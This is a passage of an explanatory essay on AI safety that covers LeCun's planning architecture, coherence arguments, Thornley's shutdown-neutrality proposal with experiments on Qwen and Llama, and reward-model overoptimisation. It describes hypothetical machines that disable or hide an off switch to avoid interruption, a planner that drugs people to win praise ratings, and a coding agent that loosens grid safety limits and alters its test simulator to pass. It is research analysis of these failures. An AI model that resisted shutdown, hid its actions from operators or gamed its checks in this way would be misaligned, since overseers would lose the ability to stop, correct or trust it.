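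Another possible advantage of explicit planning is that people could inspect a plan before the machine acts and reject it if it includes a catastrophe, as *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a forum post about the 2022 paper, suggests. Zholus and colleagues built a network that might help by turning RoboJEPA's predicted representations into video. However, the network makes up some of the motion between predicted frames, so the video isn't a complete record of what the planner predicted. The forum post also warns that a sufficiently powerful system could learn to model such checks and avoid them.

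### Testing a guardrail on the tank

The robot experiments don't test LeCun's safety claim, because neither planner's cost includes a guardrail. The tank example can show how a guardrail would work. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 5 for touching the off switch, and the machine scores plans by their average cost. It also has another option, plan D, in which it hides the pump from its operators and then runs it. Plan D yields 99 litres.

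| Plan | Cost without the guardrail | Cost with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| A: run the pump | 10 | 10 |
| B: fill by hand | 2 | 2 |
| C: disable the switch, then run the pump | 1 | 6 |
| D: hide the pump, then run it | 1 | 1 |

The guardrail works if plan D is not available. It raises the cost of plan C to 6, so the machine fills the tank by hand and leaves the switch alone. If D is available, the machine hides the pump. The penalty doesn't cover this, although it has the same effect as disabling the switch because nobody can find the pump to stop it.

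A larger penalty wouldn't change this result, because even a strict rule against touching the switch would leave plan D at a cost of 1. The size of the penalty does matter for plan C. Any penalty above 1 gives plan C a higher cost than plan B, but this only helps while plan B is available. If the reserve is empty and the machine can't hide the pump, it has to choose between plan A at 10 and plan C at 6, so it disables the switch. Only a penalty above 9 would prevent that. Designers who express a guardrail as a cost therefore have to set that cost high enough for the situation in which breaking the guardrail would help the machine most.

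A better guardrail would penalise the result instead of the action. The designers could add 5 to the cost of any plan that leaves the operators unable to stop the pump. Plans C and D would then both cost 6, and the planner would choose plan B even with D available. This is the most promising form of LeCun's proposal, but it is much harder to build because the guardrail has to detect from the world model's predictions whether people are still in control, whereas a sensor can detect contact with a switch.

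### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that some of LeCun's proposed costs would make a machine harder to control. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, starts with a cost for a low battery. If the machine predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to or, better still, to get into a position where it can recharge itself without permission. A cost for pain gives it a reason to control anyone who might cause it pain. A curiosity drive gives it a reason to escape people who don't offer it enough novelty.

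He thinks removing those three costs wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for the machine to learn at all, and a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell would create similar incentives. He also considers the objection that people have the same drives and can still be excellent colleagues, and replies that people have other motives too, including kindness and a wish to follow norms. A machine without such motives might cooperate only while doing so served its aims.

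LeCun proposes social motives, such as finding human company rewarding and human pain unpleasant, but his paper doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes sketches one method, in which people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, is in pain or is praising the robot. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings and freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines a machine that straps people into beds and gives them morphine and heroin until they thank it. The scene might get the highest ratings for company, joy and praise, and the lowest for pain. He sees no strong reason to expect that a machine wouldn't do this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would. The frozen network and the critic would both have to score situations unlike any they had learned from, and the planner's search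 would tend to pick out those they wrongly gave a low cost.

A commenter objected that the cost module would receive representations from the world model, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make one part of the problem less severe, but he added that the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its representations may change while the cost module is supposed to stay fixed. This could affect any learned guardrail, including one meant to recognise whether operators can still stop the pump. Another commenter suggested making the world model learn so slowly that it would change little in any five-year period. That might keep its representations usable by the cost module, but the system would lose much of the ability to learn quickly that LeCun wants it to have.

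The tank calculation and Byrnes's battery argument both apply only to a machine that can foresee interference and prevent it. RoboJEPA has no battery cost and no critic, so Byrnes's argument concerns the full architecture, not the robots that exist. People have both selfish and social drives and are sometimes kind, which he takes as decent evidence that a suitable intrinsic cost is possible, but he says nobody knows how to write one.

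### A cost function that changes

In the discussion of the *Safety Implications* post, one reader asked how a machine that minimises a cost differs from one that maximises a utility. Another pointed to the configurator, which changes the weights. The machine's cost function can therefore change from one day to the next, so one fixed utility function may not describe its behaviour.

A machine like that can lose resources for no benefit. Suppose the configurator gives more weight to power in the morning and to quietness in the evening. In the morning the machine gives up a litre of fuel to swap a quiet pump for a powerful one, and in the evening it gives up another litre to swap them back. If it runs neither pump in between, it ends up with the same pump and two litres less fuel. A trader who knew its schedule could keep offering these swaps until the fuel ran out.

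The first reader replied that the machine still makes each decision by calculating expected value, which alone could be enough to make it seek power. The reply is correct for the tank, because the machine chooses plan C in a single decision, and changing the weights the next morning would be too late to protect the switch.

If the machine will have a different task tomorrow and its planning horizon ends tonight, it has no reason to guard against interruptions next week. But with a longer horizon and a world model that includes the configurator, it might predict that a change to the weights in its cost will leave the tank empty. It would then have a reason to prevent the change, as Omohundro expected of systems with goals to protect.

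The configurator can also weaken the guardrails. In the 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost terms are immutable, but the configurator can change their weights. If it reduced the weight on the switch penalty from 1 to 0.1, the penalty would fall from 5 to 0.5. Plan C's cost would then be 1.5, again lower than plan B's, although nobody had altered the guardrail itself. Designers could prevent this by making the weights on the guardrails immutable too.

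### LeCun's confidence in engineering

LeCun's public answer to such worries is general. At a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the risk from AI to that of air travel and argued that properly engineered systems are extremely unlikely to cause major harm. A commenter on the *Safety Implications* post reads his earlier exchange with Russell similarly. In the commenter's view, LeCun expects to add safeguards that let people recover when a machine behaves badly, rather than specify human values perfectly in advance.

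The comparison with aircraft is reasonable for many faults. If a robot drops cups or runs a pump for too long, engineers can observe the failure, add a cost term and test the robot again. This works only if people notice the failure and can still intervene. The comparison does not hold for a machine that chooses plan D, because it hides the pump from the people who would have to correct it, while a cracked wing does nothing to avoid inspection.

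## What expected-utility maximisation adds

LeCun's critics are right that minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, at least for a planner that compares average costs. If an outcome has cost *C* and utility *U* = −*C*, the average of *U* is minus the average of *C*, so the plan with the lowest average cost also has the highest expected utility. In the tank example, plans A, B and C have average costs of 10, 2 and 1, and so expected utilities of −10, −2 and −1. The machine chooses plan C on either scale and disables the off switch.

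Beyond this change of sign, expected-utility theory identifies the conditions under which an agent's choices fit some utility function, even if nobody gave the agent one.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Plan A is a lottery with a 0.9 chance of a full tank and a 0.1 chance of an empty one. Plan B is a lottery with only one possible outcome.

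Let *X* ≻ *Y* mean that the agent strictly prefers *X* to *Y*, and *X* ≽ *Y* that it finds *X* at least as good. Let *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* be the lottery that gives *X* with probability *p* and otherwise gives *Z*. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, sets out the four axioms:

- Completeness: for all *X* and *Y*, *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
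- Continuity: if *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z*. The agent will risk the worst result for a high enough chance of the best, but not for a low enough one.
- Independence: if *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for every *Z* and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of a third result to both sides doesn't change the preference.

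According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that *X* ≽ *Y* exactly when the expected value of *u* is at least as high for *X* as for *Y*.

An observer could work out such a function from the agent's choices. Suppose a full tank has a utility of 1 and an empty tank 0. To find the utility of 98 litres, the observer looks for the gamble between full and empty that the machine ranks equally with it. For a machine that minimises its average shortfall, this is a 98% chance of a full tank, because both options have an average shortfall of 2 litres. The utility of 98 litres is therefore 0.98.

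The values 1 and 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves every choice unchanged. *u* is unique except for its scale and zero point. For example, if utility is minus the cost, adding 100 turns it into the number of litres in the tank. The three plans then have expected utilities of 90, 98 and 99, and plan C still has the highest.

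Other changes can alter the choice even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. Suppose 100 litres has a utility of 1, 99 litres 0.5, 98 litres 0.4 and an empty tank 0. More water is still better, but plan A now has an expected utility of 0.9 and plan C 0.5. This machine also maximises expected utility, and it leaves the off switch alone. Both machines satisfy the axioms, so the axioms alone don't make a machine choose plan C.

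### Planners that break the axioms

A planner can minimise a cost without maximising expected utility. For example, a planner that scores only the most likely result of each plan chooses plan A, and it violates independence. It prefers a full tank for certain to 98 litres for certain. But if both options also carry a 60% chance of an empty tank, an empty tank is the most likely result of each, so the planner gives both a cost of 100 and no longer prefers the full tank.

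The theorem describes one set of preferences at a time, so a planner whose costs change between tasks, such as the one that kept swapping its pumps, departs from the theory in a different way. A satisficer accepts any option above a set standard, so it need not pick the one with the highest expected utility either.

A planner that does not maximise expected utility can still be unsafe. For example, a machine that judges each plan by its worst possible result violates continuity but still disables the switch. It prefers a full tank to 98 litres and 98 litres to an empty tank, but it always chooses 98 litres over a gamble between full and empty, however good the odds, because the gamble could leave the tank empty.

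In this example, breaking the axiom makes the machine more dangerous. A machine that minimises average cost prefers plan C to plan A only if the chance of interruption is above 1 in 100. A machine that minimises the worst case prefers plan C even if the chance is one in a billion. But if its world model includes any chance that the switch will still stop the pump after being disabled, plan C also has a worst case of 100, and the worst-case machine fills the tank by hand. The machine that minimises average cost would still choose plan C if disabling the switch failed up to about 1% of the time.

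### The coherence argument

Omohundro and Yudkowsky have argued that sufficiently capable systems will behave like expected-utility maximisers whatever their designers intended, because any other behaviour is wasteful. The usual illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and 100 pennies. A trader sells it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, then the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent now has the apple and 97 pennies. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one penny.

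In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects all four of the argument's claims as they stand, though he thinks weaker versions of some may be true. The first is that money pumps exist for agents that violate any of the four axioms. The second is that developers will put so much effort into making advanced AI competent that nobody will be able to exploit it with a money pump. The third, which is meant to follow from the first two, is that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and act as if it maximises expected utility. The fourth, which must hold for this conclusion to matter, is that it helps people predict what the AI will do.

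### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion rules out no policy. For any policy, we can define a utility *U*(*h*, *a*) that is 1 if the policy would take action *a* after the history of events *h*, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises this utility. A float valve and a robot that only twitches each maximise a utility of this kind, but neither would resist being switched off.

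The same construction applies to the fruit trader's victim. Bales points out that the victim's choices make sense if it values a banana most at the first trade, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third. An observer who is free to define outcomes this finely can describe even an agent caught in a money pump as a perfect maximiser.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agreed that the theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, but she doubted that Yudkowsky had meant that it does. She read him as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. She thinks people should still worry about goal-directed agents, because they are the main source of risk and powerful ones may be needed to defend against others. She also accepted that the model is nearly empty without further limits on the utility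 function.

Shah's view is closer to hers than the exchange might suggest. He thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on facts about people and training, not on the theorem. He points out that in a world without chance, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be very strange if that alone implied a catastrophe.

One commenter later defended the argument by writing that training grades systems on results, so a system that ran in circles for its own sake would score badly and training would remove the tendency. Another replied that this is a good argument, but that it adds a premise the original lacked, namely that the system cares about outcomes. The second commenter seems right. If a system pursues future outcomes, Omohundro's reasons for it to protect itself can apply. Whether training produces such a system is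 an empirical question and can't be deduced from the axioms.

### Are there coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley found that none of the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite proves the link they claim between avoiding dominated strategies and maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve them, since they show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies directly, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

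This leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will trade. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that they are compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on it.

Completeness is a real constraint, even though an agent has to choose something, because it forbids what Thornley calls preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it lacks a preference between them but isn't indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. The same person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change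 that. If it doesn't, they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

Thornley proposes that an agent with a gap can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar, and a trader offers the album in exchange for both. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. If the trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, an agent without this policy may accept again and lose a dollar for nothing. An agent with the policy keeps the album, because it has already turned down the egg and the dollar together. Refusing the trade doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

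Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he could easily complete the theorem. He would use the penny-a-trade cycle to enforce transitivity, and where an agent had no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction helped the money pump. Thornley answered that the cycle only shows that strict preferences mustn't run in a circle, which is weaker than transitivity, and that his own policy blocks the swaps. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely: any strategy that doesn't maximise utility could be replaced by a strictly better one. It then proves that this is false in general.

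Another commenter objected more modestly that Thornley's agent needs to know which trades are coming, reason backwards from them and stick to a special policy, and still ends up very close to an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley agreed that this is true of an agent with a single gap, but said that an agent can have any number of gaps and then behave quite differently. He also granted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may well get something close to an expected-utility maximiser. He was arguing that an agent built in some other way would not be forced to become one.

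### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

Bales is less sure than Thornley that the money pump for completeness fails, at least as a way to predict behaviour. Bales's own objection to the claim about the axioms concerns continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a risk, whether it is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. The tank machine that judges plans by their worst case makes a similar trade when it gives up a litre to remove a tiny chance of interruption. Such trades may be unwise, but they don't guarantee a loss, so they aren't a money pump.

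He also doubts that competent systems will make themselves immune to money pumps. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals *Z*, *X*, *Y*, Bob ranks them *X*, *Y*, *Z*, and Carol ranks them *Y*, *Z*, *X*. Majorities then prefer *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z*, and *Z* to *X*. If this weakness cost companies much, they would probably have found another way to vote.

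Consistent preferences also protect an agent less than they seem to. Fraudsters usually exploit people by lying to them, which would work just as well on someone whose preferences satisfied every axiom. An agent could put the effort of making its preferences consistent into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market better. An agent that describes the world in enough detail also can't calculate expected utility exactly in practice.

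Bales still thinks that pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a system would resist being switched off without some further claim about what its utility function contains. Bales gives the example of a system that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such a system would have Omohundro's reasons to survive and acquire resources.

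### Preferences with a gap around shutdown

If capable agents can have incomplete preferences, engineers might be able to make use of that incompleteness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) is based on this idea. It starts from two theorems, one of them Thornley's own, which suggest that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when they are shut down. If such an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long run, and it may then resist shutdown. Any small improvement to the short run may make it seek shutdown.

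Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition he calls POST. An agent might prefer a one-hour run that makes ten paperclips to a one-hour run that makes five. But it would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run, however many paperclips either produced. He uses "no preference" to mean only that the agent would choose between them at random.

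An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be no use as a safeguard. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, since someone may shut it down despite its resistance or fail to shut it down when it doesn't resist. Resisting therefore changes how likely the agent is to run for any given length of time without ruling any length out, so a further condition can apply.

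Thornley explains the condition with an ice-cream shop where a spinning wheel decides the customer's flavour. The shop assistant offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours will refuse, because they would gain nothing from it. Likewise, an agent with no preference among lengths of run won't use resources to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this neutrality, and he proves that it follows from POST and other conditions he expects competent agents to satisfy.

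His worked example is an agent that cares only about paperclips.

| Option | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting gives 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing shutdown gives 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short, and 3 instead of 2 if it is long. Resisting gives one fewer at either length and only changes which length is likely, so the neutral agent allows shutdown. In a stronger version of the rule, the agent adds up the expected utility at each length and ignores how likely each length is. The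 totals are 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 2 = 2 for resisting.

The same rule excludes plan C for the tank. Suppose that the off switch stops the machine as well as the pump, and that a disabled switch still has a slight chance of working. If the machine runs to the end, plan A gives 100 litres and plan C gives 99. If someone stops it, the tank is empty under both plans. Plan C is worse in one case and better in neither, so a neutral machine never chooses it while plan A is available. Plan D, in which the machine hides the pump, also costs a litre and is excluded for the same reason. The guardrail against touching the switch did not rule out plan D. Neutrality does, without anyone having to list the ways of evading control.

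The rule guarantees this only if resistance reduces how much the machine can deliver. If the machine could disable the switch and still deliver 100 litres, plan C would be no worse than plan A at either length, and neutrality wouldn't exclude it.

### Training neutral agents

Thornley and several co-authors have developed a way to train agents with such preferences. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier runs. Its reward for each run is the share it achieved of the best possible result for a run of that length, multiplied by a factor that falls if it has chosen that length too often. The factor is

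λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where λ is a constant such as 0.9, *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, *i* is the number of the current run and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of its first ten runs. In the eleventh run, the factor is 0.9³, or about 0.73, for another long run, and 0.9⁻³, or about 1.37, for a short one. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and do as well as possible within it.

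*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) reported the first tests, in which simple agents learned to do this in gridworlds, small mazes where an agent collects coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended the method to neural networks and to mazes the agents hadn't seen in training. Each maze had a button that delayed shutdown. The neutrality score measures how evenly an agent splits its choices between shorter and longer runs, and an even split scores 1. Agents trained with this method scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two standard learning algorithms, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.

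Surprisingly, the neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, about 74% compared with 67% and 64%. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the randomness kept the agents from learning the training mazes too closely.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a more direct test on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, each model chose between runs of known length. In the test, it could accept lower scores to change the probability of an early shutdown. One prompt asks for a mayor's speech. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown with a score of 4 and a 40% chance of a late one with a score of 9, so the expected score is 6. The model can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The expected score still rises to 6.5, so a model that maximises it makes the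 change, while a neutral model doesn't.

| Model | Average probability of paying | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after training | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 0.23 | 0% |

The training had taught the models only to choose evenly between lengths, so the fall in payments is evidence for Thornley's prediction that neutrality will follow. The effect is incomplete, though, because a probability of 0.30 would still mean frequent interference if the model sampled its actions. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which goes beyond neutrality. The models were choosing between labelled options in a description, with no real shutdown to prevent.

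### What neutrality costs

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks this safeguard may sacrifice too much usefulness. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he points out that Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness relative to the run length it happens to choose. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that picks each half the time and collects every available coin counts as perfectly useful. It collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable.

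Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates the objection, arguing that the reasoning is a mistake for people because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A neutral agent has no such preference between runs of different lengths, so it isn't failing by its own standards. This defends the agent's consistency, but its users may still want the 100 coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, a claim Cullen and colleagues plan to test.

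Thorstad also questions whether the safeguard is needed. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. He argues that Thornley's theorem about complete preferences describes what an agent would do if nobody had asked it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Such an agent could maximise expected utility and still shut down. In the tank example, its utility function would have to count a cracked tank or a colleague inside it, as well as how many litres short the tank is.

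Thornley would welcome such agents. He describes neutrality as a third line of defence if developers can neither give an agent the right goals nor make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He thinks neutrality will be easier to train than either, because whether an action counts as resistance depends on complicated human preferences, while the length of a run is easy to observe. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet compared how well the different kinds of training generalise to unfamiliar situations.

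## What strong search does to an imperfect objective

A machine that never touches its off switch can still do harm if it is good at finding plans with high scores and the scores are wrong. This danger can arise whenever a procedure searches many options for the one that scores best on a measure that only approximates what people want, because the winner tends to be an option that the measure overrates. The effect is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is also the target. The machine doesn't have to maximise expected utility, plan over a long horizon or have any use for power.

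### The best of many plans

Suppose a machine draws plans at random and scores each one. The score is the plan's true value to people plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan picked at random is worth 0 on average. The highest score among 100 plans averages about 3.5.

The spread of the scores explains this figure. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Value and error have the same spread, so they contribute equally to a high score. The chosen plan is therefore worth about 1.8, and the other 1.8 is error. With a perfect measure, the best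 of 100 would be worth 2.5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal errors. The share of a high score that is true value equals the variance of the value divided by the variance of the score. If the value had a standard deviation of 1 and the errors a standard deviation of 3, this share would be 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth. The best-scoring of 100 plans would then score 7.9 on average but be worth only 0.8. Under this rule, searching through more plans always raises the average true value of the chosen plan, but by less than it raises the score.

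Researchers often measure the amount of selection by how far it moves the distribution of chosen options from the original one. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For the best of *n* options it is

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

where log is the natural logarithm. To derive it, give every plan a rank *u* between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. The original plans are spread evenly over the ranks, while the best of *n* has rank *u* with density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density over the chosen plans is the formula. For *n* = 100 it gives 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

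The formula assumes that no two options tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence, which can level off at a lower value. For example, if a machine has only two equally likely plans, no amount of selection can move it more than log 2, or about 0.7 nats, from its starting distribution.

### Rare but large errors

Now suppose the score is exactly right except for one plan in 1,000, which jams the tank's level sensor. Such a plan always scores 100 but is worth 0. The table compares this measure with the one that has normal errors.

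| Plans compared | Divergence (nats) | Average score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, sensor fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A machine that compares 10 plans has a 1% chance of finding one that jams the sensor. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. The machine always picks such a plan when it finds one, so the longest search does no better than picking at random. If jamming the sensor also flooded the workshop, and such a plan had a true value of −50, the plan it picked from 1,000 would be worth about −30 on average. An engineer who tested both measures on 10 or 100 plans would still prefer the one with the sensor fault.

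*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*². The largest error is then around 10 among 100 plans, 100 among 10,000, and 1,000 among a million. If true value follows a standard normal distribution, the highest true values among the same plans are only about 2.5, 3.9 and 4.9. The error therefore determines which plan is chosen, and that plan is worth little more than a random one.

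Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually leaves no gain in true value. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, true value keeps rising as long as it has no upper limit. "Catastrophic" in their title means that selecting for high scores doesn't increase true value, which need not be a disaster.

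They also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model to earn a high score often penalise its divergence from the original model. With the 1/*x*² tail above, a model could score a million on one response in 100,000. This would raise its average score by 10, while its divergence would be less than 0.001 nats.

### Measurements on language models

A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied what happens when developers select responses by its score. Human judgements are expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on these labels, and selected responses by the smaller models' scores.

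The scores kept rising with more selection, but true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* selection, the gain in quality closely followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to earn a higher score, needed much more divergence than best-of-*n* selection for a similar effect. The same divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of search in different methods.

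Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because under the general rule true value never goes down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length has stopped helping.

Heavy tails don't seem to be the explanation either. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores of ordinary responses looked roughly normal, although they couldn't search every possible text. They suggest that error and quality are linked, so the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. The same is true of the sensor fault, where the plans with the largest error are worthless.

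Stronger selection on an imperfect measure does not always make the true outcome worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no choice, so the effect depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that selection favours. In one case it reports, a change to a prompt raised the score for how well a model's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where further selection starts to do harm the "hacking threshold". It proves that, under mild conditions, strengthening selection either helps throughout, harms throughout, or changes direction exactly once.

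Better data moves the limit, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard, up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best of up to 8,192 responses. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more search brings no further gain and risks a loss. Doubling the limit set by the data would mean raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted their measurements very well, but for the smallest reward model log *M* without the square root fitted almost as well. The evidence for slow growth is therefore better than the evidence for this exact form.

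### From a poor result to a catastrophe

Most of these failures produce only bad text. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective would do far worse than one that knows nothing. Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a change accepted.

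The grid's objective counts a deliberate shutdown as a fault, as the tank machine's cost function does. Designers could correct this once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They also prove that a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designers want. Here *D* is the gap between the lowest acceptable value and the value an agent would achieve by pursuing an unrelated objective, and *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome.

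For instance, if the lowest acceptable value is 0.5 and an unrelated objective would yield 0.01 after an allowance for variation, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 300 megabytes, which is well within reach. Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts because they expect safe outcomes to be so rare that specifying one might take terabytes.

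The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. People's preferences are surely more regular than either version assumes, so the theorem shows how competence could lead to catastrophe, but not that this is likely.

They also prove that, even when the designers supply very little information, there is some imperfect objective and some moderate amount of search with which the agent does better than one that knows nothing. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", and the columns for the sensor fault and the normal errors both illustrate it at 10 plans.

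### Plans that work only in the world model

A planner's predictions are a second source of error. Even with a perfect cost function, a planner can choose a plan because it has wrongly predicted the outcome. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares such a plan to an adversarial example, an image adjusted until a classifier confidently mislabels it.

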